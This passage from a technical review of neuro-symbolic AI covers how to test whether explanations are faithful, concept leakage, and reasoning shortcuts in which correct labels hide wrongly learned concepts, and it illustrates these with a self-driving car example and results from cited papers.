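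This is better evidence than a proof check, because it tests whether the predictions depend on the features that the explanations mention. But the training made this result more likely. Some of the extra training examples had "unknown" in place of features that were not on the path, but none had it in place of features that were. Hiding a feature on the path therefore gave the model a kind of input that was missing from its training, which could lower its accuracy whether or not it used the feature as the explanation described. The tree also selects the most informative features, and hiding those would make almost any accurate model less accurate. A more direct test of the stated reasoning would replace the mentioned values with other realistic ones and check whether the prediction changes in the direction that the explanation implies. This would also avoid the unfamiliar "unknown" values.

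## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Hiding the features that an explanation mentions, as in the ReSS experiment, is one of several ways to test whether a model relies on its stated reasons. An auditor can start with the test that takes the least effort, which is to count how often the explanations violate the theory K. The auditor can then change a concept by hand and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, and after that delete parts of the input. The test that takes the most effort is to retrain the system with a false theory and check whether its explanations get worse.

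### Counting violations

The violation rate is

V = (number of inputs whose explanation and output together contradict K) / (number of inputs tested)

A low overall violation rate can hide a rule that the system often breaks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 street images show a red light, and the system explains 20 of them with "red light, therefore go". The system broke the rule in 2% of all the images, but in 40% of those with a red light. Stan and colleagues recommend reporting how often each constraint applies as well as how often the system violates it.

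This test compares explanations with K and does not involve inspecting the model. A program that wrote "there was a red light or a pedestrian" after every stop, without examining anything, would have a violation rate of zero.

### Changing a concept by hand

An explanation implies something about what would have happened otherwise. If the car stopped for a red light and there is no pedestrian, it should go once someone sets "red light" to zero inside the system. If there is also a pedestrian, it should still stop. An auditor can make many such changes, use K to work out the right output for each, and calculate

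A = (number of changes after which the output is what K implies) / (number of changes made)

The sample should include changes that ought not to affect the system's decision. Otherwise a system that switched between "stop" and "go" whenever any concept changed would get a perfect score. The changed concepts should also satisfy the background knowledge K. If a light always shows either red or green, the auditor has to switch green on when switching red off, or the system will receive a combination that never appeared in training.

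A car with an inference layer passes the test automatically, because the layer applies K to whatever concepts it receives. The test is more informative when the decision layer has learned its own rule, or when the network outputs the concepts and the action side by side.

### Deleting the cited evidence

Two common measures come from work by DeYoung and colleagues in 2020. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2025), in *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure*, use them for models that judge whether contracts comply with European data protection law. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its output for the input x, and r is the part of x that the explanation cites, then

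comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model becomes much less confident without the cited evidence. Sufficiency should be close to zero, which means the cited evidence supports the output almost as well as the whole input does. Feature attributions give scores instead of a definite selection, so Ikhwantri and Marijan repeat the calculation in steps of 10% of the features and average the results.

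The table applies both measures to three cars, using made-up numbers for illustration. All three face a red traffic light and a car ahead that is braking, and all report "red light, therefore stop". The first two have an inference layer. One of their extractors recognises red lights, but the other outputs "red light" in response to brake lights. The third car computes "stop" directly from the brake lights and merely lists "red light" beside it.

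| | Extractor sees the traffic light | Extractor sees brake lights | No inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "stop" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| … with the concept "red light" set to 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| … with the concept "pedestrian" set to 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| … with the traffic light covered in the image | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| … with only the traffic light visible | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
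| Comprehensiveness, concepts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, concepts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness, image | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency, image | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The car without an inference layer has the best possible sufficiency for concepts only because its output ignores them, so sufficiency means little without comprehensiveness. The car whose extractor responds to brake lights passes both tests on concepts but fails both on the image.

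A faithful explanation can have low comprehensiveness. If the extractor gives both a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.9, the probability of "stop" is 0.99, and it falls only to 0.9 without the red light. The comprehensiveness of "red light, therefore stop" is then 0.09, although the red light was a reason for stopping. An auditor who has K can calculate what probability should remain and compare it with the model's output. Covering part of an image also produces an unfamiliar picture, which can itself change the output, so it helps to cover a random region of the same size and compare the two changes.

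### What a symbolic trace leaves out

The inference layer in the example receives two numbers, 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Any extractor that outputs these numbers will produce the same trace, whether it relied on the traffic light or the brake lights. Marra and colleagues therefore consider such traces faithful only to the symbolic computation. To find out how the network arrived at its concepts, they suggest separate methods, such as identifying the circuits inside the network that carry out a computation, or training a replacement model that is easier to inspect.

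A trace is still more useful than a black box. It shows which concepts and rules led to the action, so a person can compare "red light" with the street and correct it if it is wrong. A network that goes straight from pixels to "stop" provides no intermediate concept to correct. A trace also makes faults easier to locate, because if the theory is right and the reasoning program works, a wrong action must come from the extractor. But these advantages depend on someone checking the concepts, since the trace looks equally good when they are wrong.

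### Concept leakage

Even when every concept is right, the concepts may not be the whole reason for the output. Suppose an extractor gives "red light" a score of 0.02 on an empty road and 0.15 when the car ahead is braking. Both scores count as "no red light". But if the next layer learns its own rule, it can learn to stop whenever the score is above 0.1. The explanation then lists "no red light" in both cases, even though the difference between the scores determines whether the car stops.

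Researchers study concept leakage mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then use a learned layer to predict the label from them. The 2026 paper *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* distinguishes several forms. A concept's score may carry information about other concepts or about the label, and some models also have a path from the image to the label that bypasses the concepts. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a concept's score may depend on parts of the image where the concept isn't present. High accuracy on the concepts therefore does not rule out leakage.

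An inference layer that contains K can't learn a threshold such as 0.1, which removes the easiest route for leakage, but others remain. If training on actions teaches the extractor to output 0.4 for both "red light" and "pedestrian" whenever brake lights are visible, the probability of "stop" is 0.64, even though both concepts have probabilities below 0.5.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy that the concepts cannot account for:

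Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, 0)

Suppose the driver stopped for braking traffic in 10% of the images, with no red light or pedestrian present, and the driving rule holds in the rest. If most images without a red light or pedestrian have the label "go", a predictor that knows only these two concepts can get at most 90% right. A model that gets 97% right has a leakage of seven percentage points. A value of zero doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may lose as much accuracy through other mistakes as it gains from the leak. The measure also doesn't suit models with a deliberate bypass, which can legitimately exceed the limit.

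Leakage also interferes with corrections. When a user changes the red-light score from 0.15 to 0 because there is no red light, the car stops responding to the traffic ahead and drives on. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that correcting concepts in a leaky model may lower its accuracy for this reason.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two other measures for four kinds of model. One compares how much a concept's predicted score reveals about the label with how much its true value would reveal. The other makes the same comparison for what two concepts reveal about each other. Both are zero if there is no leakage. The figures come from a single training run of each model, with automatically discovered concepts:

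| Model | Extra information about the label | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that this tends to increase leakage, which fits the figures. ECBM's leakage score is close to zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A designer who chose the model with the lowest leakage would therefore choose the one whose concepts least explain how it reached the label.

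A more direct remedy is to round each concept to "yes" or "no" before predicting the label. The scores 0.02 and 0.15 then both become "no", so the difference between them can no longer affect the prediction. In the example, accuracy falls from 97% to at most 90% if the concepts are right, but the lost accuracy came from information that the explanation did not show.

Rounding also removes uncertainty that the system can legitimately use. When a red light and a pedestrian each have a probability of 0.4, rounding turns both into "no" and changes the action from "stop" to "go". If the probabilities are accurate and independent, "go" is right for only 36% of such images. The accuracy lost by using hard concepts therefore depends on how often the extractor is unsure, so a drop after rounding does not by itself prove leakage. Rounding also does not stop an extractor from learning to output "yes"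 for "red light" when an image shows brake lights, which is a grounding error.

### Retraining with a false theory

None of these tests shows whether the theory improved the explanations. Comparing the system with one trained without any theory is a start, but adding a theory also adds a loss term, extra inputs or extra text, which might help whatever they contained. A better control is a shuffled theory, with the same number and form of rules but with the concepts swapped. The driving rule might become "stop if and only if there is a green light or a parked car". The designer retrains the system with the same settings and calculates

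Δ = Q(trained with K) − Q(trained with shuffled K)

where Q is a measure of explanation quality, such as the share of explanations that satisfy the true theory and name concepts that are really in the image. If Δ is close to zero for several different shuffles, the content of the theory contributed nothing.

The choice of Q matters because a car trained only on actions could do just as well with the shuffled rule. Its extractor could learn to output "green light" for red lights and "parked car" for pedestrians. Every action would still be correct, and "green light, therefore stop" would be a faithful explanation of the symbolic step. We could detect the mislabeling only by comparing the concepts with the image.

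*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) applied a control of this kind to language models that receive facts related to each input, replacing those facts with random ones in both training and testing. Across 12 datasets, the models did no better with the relevant facts than with random ones, which suggests that they made little use of the facts' content. The experiments measured task performance, not explanations, and the models are now old. Still, an explanation that cited one of the relevant facts would have needed strong evidence to be credible.

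Other experiments remove rules instead of shuffling them. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sums, and used an ontology to make some readings of the digits more probable than others. The concept score below, from 0 to 1, combines missed concepts and false alarms:

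| Theory used in training | Correct sums | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 98.8% | 0.498 |
| Without the rule about the order of the digits | 98.6% | 0.260 |
| Also without the rules about odd and even digits | 98.6% | 0.211 |
| No added rules | 98.6% | 0.222 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the rule about order, which supplied information that can't be learned from the sums' labels, because 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same label. The other rules made little difference. Accuracy on the sums hardly changed, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the whole theory was useless.

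The gain was much smaller on real driving images with six concepts, where the score was 0.362 with the ontology's soft rules and 0.332 without them. Accuracy on the action was about 77% in both cases.

A shuffled control has to scramble the property being tested. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) describes controls for a system that adds a block of text from an ontology to a language model's prompt. One control puts the block's sentences in random order. This leaves the facts within each sentence intact, so it tests only whether the order matters. Another replaces the names of the classes that the question starts from with labels such as "Entity-1". To test whether the content matters, the design replaces the block with one written for a different question, or with random sections about unrelated classes, cut to the same length as the original.

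### Explanations with and without knowledge

Few studies compare the explanations of the same network with and without injected knowledge. *Ontology-Based Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Smirnov, Ponomarev and Agafonov, 2024) examines how ontologies affect both prediction quality and explainability. *Studying Trustworthiness of Neural-Symbolic Models for Enterprise Model Classification via Post-Hoc Explanation* (Smirnov, Agafonov and Shilov, 2024) reports a smaller experiment that shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret.

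The task was to sort 112 diagrams of companies into eight classes, such as process models and goal models. The network received only the number of nodes of each type, for 20 types. The theory had one rule per type, for example that a diagram with a "Rule" node can belong to only three of the classes. One version of the network used the rules in a semantic loss. Another received eight extra inputs indicating which classes the rules allowed.

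The extra inputs raised average accuracy from 92.9% to 97.3%, while with the semantic loss it was 92.0%. To examine the explanations, the researchers trained a second network to predict the node types from the first network's activity. On average, the second network did about equally well for all three versions. When they took the best result for each node type, the version with extra inputs came first for 15 of the 20, and they concluded that it deserves more trust.

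The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The node types were inputs to the network, so finding them in its activity shows only that the information was still there, and the classification may not have depended on it. The extra inputs were also calculated from the node types, which would make those types easier to read from the activity whether or not the network used them. A more direct test would have been to delete the "Rule" nodes from a diagram and check whether the predicted class changed.

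Results in chemistry are more favourable. Mossakowski's *Neuro-symbolic integration for ontology-based classification of structured objects* describes networks that learn from a chemical ontology before predicting whether molecules are toxic. Learning from the ontology can improve the predictions, and it directs the networks' attention to more meaningful groups of atoms. However, attention shows where a network gathers information, which may not be what determines its output. Removing the highlighted groups and calculating comprehensiveness would help to show whether the predictions depend on them.

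*OCCAM* (2026) uses an ontology only after training. The method changes images to find out which concepts affect a classifier, and a language model then describes how the classifier works. People and language models rated from 1 to 5 how well each description fitted a set of images. Organising the evidence in an ontology gave the highest ratings, while putting it in a structured file format without an ontology did not help. All versions averaged above 4, so there was little room for improvement. The evidence about the classifier was the same with or without the ontology, so the gain came from using that evidence better. Because the judges compared the descriptions with images and not with the classifier's behaviour, their ratings measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

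Some systems use background knowledge in two places, which makes any gain harder to attribute. *NEURON* (2026) supplies a medical ontology both to the models that make predictions about patients and to the language model that writes the explanations. If doctors preferred the result, the reason might be better predictions or only explanations that draw on more medical knowledge. A designer could separate the two effects by testing four versions, with the ontology in both parts, in only the prediction models, in only the language model, and in neither.

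### How researchers evaluate explanations

These comparisons each use a different measure. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies and found that evaluation methods also vary widely across the wider literature, and that few studies involve human subjects. They want researchers to report faithfulness and constraint violations alongside accuracy, and to include users or auditors in the evaluation when the stakes are high. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet, 2026) labels the evidence for each benefit as measured, formal, merely claimed or not evaluated. Readers can use the same labels for a claim that a system is "explainable by design", which often describes the system's structure rather than a test result.

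Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, some of whom could see how a model worked. Surprisingly, these participants were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes than the others, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. Asking people whether they like or understand an explanation would have missed this. A better study would give them some wrong explanations and count how many they catch.

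## How a correct theory can still yield false explanations

The car that outputs "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights takes a reasoning shortcut, even though its rule is true and its training labels are correct. A correct extractor would have the same training loss as the faulty one, so training does not favor the correct one.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, distinguish confusing one concept with another from satisfying an implication by never asserting its premise. A network that never asserts the premise does not use the concept "red light", whereas one that confuses pedestrians with red lights does, so its explanations look normal.

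### Counting the alternatives

Marconato and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in which the training set has only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network reads each image separately, so it must assign a value to each of the four digits. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9, and six add up to 5. Any of the ten can go with any of the six, so 60 assignments fit the training data, and only one is intended.

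One of the other 59 reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both sums still come out right, and the system explains the first label as "3 + 6 = 9". The arithmetic is correct, but the picture shows a 4 and a 5.

New sums would help, but more images of the same two sums would not. If the training set also contains 5 + 5 = 10, the network has to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Including 5 + 3 = 8 too determines the other two digits and leaves none of the 59 alternatives.

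In the driving example, even a complete set of images leaves alternatives. Two concepts have four joint values: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. A remapping specifies what the extractor outputs for each of them. "Neither" has to stay as it is, because it is the only value that means "go". The other three all mean "stop", so the extractor can output any of the three for each of them. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that leave every action correct, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The table shows the intended one and two of the others:

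| What is in the street | Intended output | Everything becomes a red light | Concepts swapped | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian only | red light only | red light only | stop |
| Red light only | red light only | red light only | pedestrian only | stop |
| Both | both | red light only | both | stop |

This count assumes that both outputs can depend on everything in the image. Suppose instead that the "pedestrian" output can respond only to pedestrians and the "red light" output only to red lights. Each output must then be "no" when its own object is absent, or the car would stop on an empty road. When there is only a pedestrian, the "pedestrian" output must be "yes", since nothing else can make the car stop. The same argument applies to the red light, so only the intended remapping remains. But in practice the same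 network receives the whole photograph, including both objects, so designers can't assume this separation.

The number of remappings grows quickly. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings leave every action correct.

### When only the intended concepts fit

The same reasoning works for any theory that assigns one label to each combination of concepts. Let g be the true combination, β(g) the label that K assigns to it, and α(g) the combination that the extractor outputs instead. A remapping α is a shortcut if it changes some combination but leaves every label in the training data correct:

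α(g) ≠ g for some g, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

The number of shortcuts is therefore

(number of remappings the network can learn that keep every training label) − 1,

where the 1 is the intended remapping. If all combinations occur in training and the network can learn any remapping, each label contributes a factor of M^M, where M is the number of combinations that lead to it. The driving rule gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27.

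The number of shortcuts therefore depends on the theory as well as the data. Marconato and colleagues compare two theories about the same pair of yes-or-no concepts, a and b, which count as 1 or 0. If the label is 2a + b, each of the four combinations has its own label, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is "a or b", three combinations share a label, as in the driving rule. The training objective also affects the number of shortcuts if it includes more than the labels.

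This formula counts only definite remappings, in which the extractor always gives the same output for the same true combination. An extractor can also hedge, for example by giving "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. Marconato and colleagues review a 2025 theorem by Bortolotti and others that covers both cases. If there are no definite shortcuts, every extractor that fits the labels perfectly also predicts the right concepts. Writing f for the learned extractor and f* for the correct one,

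if the count is 0 and β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every input x, then f(x) = f*(x) for every input x.

The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines its label. The inference layer must also become less certain of the label when the extractor hedges between combinations with different labels. For any mixture with weight λ between 0 and 1,

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y ),

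where β(·)_y is the probability of label y. Probabilistic layers meet this condition. If the extractor hedges equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, the layer gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each, so hedging can't produce a confident label.

Hedging between combinations with the same label does not have this drawback. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for combinations that a shortcut can exchange in this way, such as the three that mean "stop". The data do not favour any member of the set, so the best a network can do is spread its probability over all of them. Networks with independent outputs usually commit to one instead, as they did in the experiments with two lights.

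### What more data can achieve

Three learnability results show when training on labels guarantees good concepts. The first, by Yang and others, is negative. Count how many combinations of concepts each label rules out, and average this over the labels in the data. If the average is below the maximum, which is all combinations but one, some extractor makes no errors on labels while its error on concepts is arbitrarily large. Marconato and colleagues give it in this form:

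if E_y[number of combinations c that contradict y under K] < |C| − 1, then some f has R_Y(f) = 0 and R_C(f) → ∞.

Here |C| is the number of combinations, and R_Y and R_C are the average losses on labels and concepts. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the images have each label, an average of 2 combinations are ruled out, less than 3. The average would reach 3 only if the car never had to stop in any training image, and then the training set would contain no pedestrians or red lights.

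The second result, by Wang and others, is more encouraging, but it requires one network that reads each item separately, as with the digits. Take an input made of k copies of the same concept. If different concepts always give different labels for such inputs, a low error rate on labels guarantees a low error rate on concepts:

if β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′, then R_C(f) ≤ O(R_Y(f)^(1/k)) as R_Y(f) → 0,

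where R_C and R_Y are now error rates. Addition meets the condition because 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. "Exactly one of the two is on" does not, since two lights that are both on get the same label as two that are both off. The guarantee weakens as k grows, because the number of training examples it requires grows roughly as 1/ε^k for a concept error of ε.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that repeated inputs of this kind are often not valid in practice. Neither of the two sums in the digit example contains the same digit twice. Their own result starts from a different assumption, that the network already sorts images correctly into groups, one per concept, and only has to find out which name belongs to which group. Each training example then limits the possible names, and learning becomes a constraint satisfaction problem, like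 a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit. The task is learnable if and only if the puzzle has one solution. In that case, a concept error of at most ε requires

N > (1/κ) × log(|B|/ε)

training examples, where |B| is the number of possible concept sequences and κ is the smallest probability of any of them. For pairs of digits that are all equally likely, |B| is 100 and κ is 0.01, so an error of 1% requires about 920 examples.

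If several ways of assigning concepts to inputs fit both the theory and the labels, more examples cannot identify the right one. A proof by He and Li shows that with unlimited data the average concept error is at most d/L, where L is the number of concepts and d is the number of concepts on which those assignments disagree. For example, suppose the label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 9. The digits 0 and 9 are then interchangeable, while the labels determine the other eight, so the bound is 2/10. In He and Li's experiments with handwritten digits, addition and multiplication were learnable, but tasks with a lot of disagreement kept a high concept error regardless of the number of training examples.

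The assumption about groups is strong but does not always remove the ambiguity. In the example with two sums, requiring different readings for different digits still leaves 36 of the 60 assignments.

### Symmetries in the theory

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) also treats the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, and traces shortcuts to symmetries. A symmetry is a way of exchanging concept names that turns every solution into another solution. In one example, four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last digits add up to 3 and the middle two do as well. Exchanging 1 and 2 keeps both sums correct. Even if each digit may appear only once, eight ways of assigning digits to the images satisfy the constraints.

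Checking for shortcuts by exchanging two names at a time can miss some of them. A theory passes this test if every exchange breaks a constraint. Takemura and colleagues prove that a theory without shortcuts always passes, but a theory that passes may still have them. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the theory requires only that each digit is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two names breaks a constraint, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both fit, because all three names can rotate together. The same problem explains the result of the earlier experiment with digits from 0 to 4, where the only constraint was that the second digit followed the first and the network did no better than guessing.

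Their program therefore searches for every kind of alternative. It uses a solver to check that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then forbids that mapping and looks for another. If the solver finds none, the constraints determine the concepts. They applied it to eight benchmark tasks and stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives. Six of the tasks are shown here:

| Task | Alternatives, any mapping | Alternatives, one-to-one mappings only |
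|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two bits is 1 (MNIST-XOR) | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 (MNIST-Half) | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 9 (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 35 | 1 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours (Kandinsky) | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Computer-generated objects (CLE4EVR) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The last three tasks used between two and eight made-up examples instead of the full training data. Extra examples can only remove alternatives, so the counts with the full data may be lower, except where they are already zero.

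A zero in the last column means there are no one-to-one alternatives, which rules out shortcuts only if something prevents the network from merging concepts. MNIST-Half has a zero, but a network can still read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and get all the training sums right. Merging is common in the driving example too, where only 5 of the 26 shortcuts are one-to-one. The car that reports every reason to stop as a red light, for example, is merging concepts. The program also doesn't check whether the theory is true, or whether training will find the intended solution when it is the only one.

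Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once the solver finds it, but proving that none exists may take exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and finding the smallest set of additional constraints that removes them is NP-hard. In practice, the check took about half a second or less on all eight tasks.

In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) found that the definition of symmetry applies the same exchange of names to every concept, which makes no sense when one concept is a colour and another is a shape, or for the separate yes-or-no detectors in BDD-OIA. When Xu allowed each concept its own exchange, symmetries explained all the pairs of solutions on CLE4EVR. Keeping a single exchange and adding dummy values until all concepts had the same number made symmetries appear to miss 91% of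 those pairs. This criticism doesn't affect the search for alternatives, which doesn't use symmetries.

For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves that symmetries of this kind explain every alternative exactly when the combinations that fit can be described by parity equations, such as "an even number of these concepts are true". The two combinations in which both lights are on or both are off meet this condition. The three that mean "stop" do not, because the number of solutions to a set of parity equations is always a power of two. Exchanging "yes" and "no" for both concepts turns "pedestrian only" into "red light only", but it also turns "both" into "neither", which means "go". Symmetries in this technical sense therefore do not explain the best-known shortcut. The "or" rule does have a looser symmetry, since it stays the same when pedestrians and red lights trade places, but this accounts only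 for swapping the two concepts, not for merging them.

### How often trained networks take shortcuts

The theory shows which shortcuts are possible, but a network may still happen to learn the right concepts. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, ten times per task. In 94 of 40,000 predictions, the networks got the correct result from wrong digits. In all 94, the result was a product equal to zero, where one factor can be any digit if the other is zero. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all such errors occurred in products equal to 7 instead. Under one version of the theory, twelve other results were also ambiguous, but the networks made no such errors on them.

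Shortcuts are far more common when the training data are more ambiguous. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in a paper also titled *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured the concepts that four kinds of system learned without concept labels. MNIST-EvenOdd restricts which pairs of digits appear and labels each pair only with its sum. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) illustrates the ambiguity with the label 10, which fits nine pairs of digits, so a network could read them all as 8 and 2. In Kand-Logic, the concepts are the shapes and colours of simple figures. "Collapse" is the share of possible concept values that the network never outputs.

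| System | MNIST-EvenOdd: concepts correct | Collapse | Kand-Logic: concepts correct | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 79% | 36% | 64% |
| Semantic loss | 8% | 68% | 35% | 73% |
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 67% | 39% | 66% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 73% | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would get about 10% of the digits and about a third of the shapes and colours right. Three of the four systems did worse than guessing on the digits, because a shortcut makes a network misread a given digit the same way every time. The choice of architecture made little difference, which fits the theory. All systems that apply K strictly have the same definite shortcuts, because they all assign the same label to a definite combination of concepts.

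High label accuracy can hide false explanations. For example, van Krieken and colleagues' network with independent outputs got 99.6% of its sums right but only 43% of the digits.

The concept scores are also low on real driving images. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured 0.08 out of 1 for DeepProbLog, with a collapse of 82%. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts than the digit experiments, because networks also get many of the actions wrong on such images (almost a quarter in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*). Some of the wrong concepts are therefore probably ordinary recognition errors, though the cause makes little difference to someone who has to rely on the explanations.

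### When the rule changes

A shortcut that is harmless under one rule can be dangerous under another. For the ambulance that reuses the car's extractor, suppose the emergency rule is to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian. The table shows what happens if the extractor reports every reason to stop as a red light:

| What is in the street | Extractor's output | Ordinary rule | Emergency: right action | Emergency: ambulance's action |
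|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light only | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop | **go** |
| Both | red light only | stop | stop | **go** |

The ambulance explains its action as "emergency and no pedestrian, therefore go". This satisfies the new rule and truthfully reports the symbolic step.

Of the 27 remappings, four, including the intended one, give the right action in every emergency. Another eight make the ambulance stop unnecessarily at red lights. The remaining 15 make it drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian. All 27 would have scored perfectly under the ordinary rule, so no test of the original car's actions could have distinguished them.

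Adding a concept can lead to more errors of this kind. In another example from Marconato and colleagues, designers train the car further with a rule that it must stop at stop signs. The extractor may then also label stop signs as red lights, because that concept already makes the car stop.

### Are correct labels enough?

Marconato and colleagues say shortcuts are not a problem if the only goal is accurate predictions that obey the theory, because a shortcut changes neither the accuracy of the predictions nor their consistency with the theory. This partly supports the objection that a car only needs to stop at the right moments, even if its explanation for stopping is wrong.

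But this holds only if the rule stays the same and the training data covered the combinations that the system will meet. For example, the network that learned from two sums reads 5 as 6 and 3 as 1, so it would calculate 5 + 3 as 7, although the rules of addition have not changed. Only 6 of the 60 assignments that fit its training data give the right answer for this new sum. In the driving example, the labels would stay correct under the ordinary rule, because the training images already covered all four combinations.

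Reusing the extractor requires true concepts, as the ambulance shows. Formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that a system always has some property, also requires them. Engineers might use such a program to prove that the ambulance never drives on when there is a pedestrian. The proof would succeed, because the inference layer obeys that rule and the extractor never outputs "pedestrian". But the program can only prove statements about the concept the network has learned, which here has nothing to do with people in the street.

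Explanations need true concepts even if the system never changes. If a car stops suddenly and correctly for a pedestrian but its explanation says "red light", an investigator will look for a fault in the traffic signals, and a passenger who can't see a red light will conclude that the car made a mistake. A manufacturer that needs only the right actions can reasonably tolerate the shortcut, but it shouldn't present the concepts as the car's reasons for stopping.

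## Detecting and preventing wrongly learned concepts

Developers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks known to have shortcuts, and countrss, a program that counts the shortcuts in a task.

### Counting before training

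countrss represents each possible remapping as a table of zeros and ones that shows which output stands for which true concept. It then writes a logical formula requiring every training label to stay correct, and a solver counts the tables that satisfy it. The count includes the intended mapping, so a result of 1 means that there are no shortcuts.

In one example, the input is three handwritten bits, and the label says either whether all three are 1 or whether an odd number of them are:

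| Training data | "All three are 1" | "An odd number are 1" |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example, labelled "true" | 48 | 192 |
| One example, labelled "false" | 336 | 192 |

These numbers fit a simple calculation. Suppose each output reads a different one of the three bits and either copies it, reverses it, always gives 0, or always gives 1. That makes 3! × 4³ = 384 candidates. With complete data, the "all three" rule forces every output to copy, which leaves only the 6 possible orders. The "odd number" rule also allows the network to reverse any two bits, which multiplies the count by 4.

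The program assumes that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines its label. It covers every task in rsbench except the real driving images of BDD-OIA. Large tasks are also a problem. Takemura and colleagues point out that a task with 18 three-valued concepts has about 387 million combinations, too many to list. Their method is more practical for such tasks because it searches for a single alternative, which is enough to show that a task is ambiguous.

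### Measuring concepts on a small labelled sample

After training, someone has to compare the extractor's concepts with the images. The table shows how three versions of the driving example would score on the usual measures, given 100 images with 25 of each combination of pedestrians and red lights. F1 combines missed concepts and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. Collapse is the share of the four combinations that the extractor never outputs.

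| Extractor | Actions correct | Combinations correct | F1, "pedestrian" | F1, "red light" | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports every reason to stop as a red light | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Swaps the two concepts | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Collapse shows whether a model merges concepts but not whether it swaps them, so it can't replace the other measures. In the rsbench experiments, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse on the shapes and colours of Kand-Logic, but their concept F1 was only 0.35. F1 is safer than accuracy for rare concepts, because if 2% of images contain a pedestrian, an extractor that never reports one is still 98% accurate.

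A random sample may contain few of the images that would reveal a shortcut, such as those of pedestrians without a red light, so it is better to select some images with each combination of the two. A consistent shortcut will show up in the first few. Showing that errors are rare takes more labels, because even if the extractor gets 20 out of 20 right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

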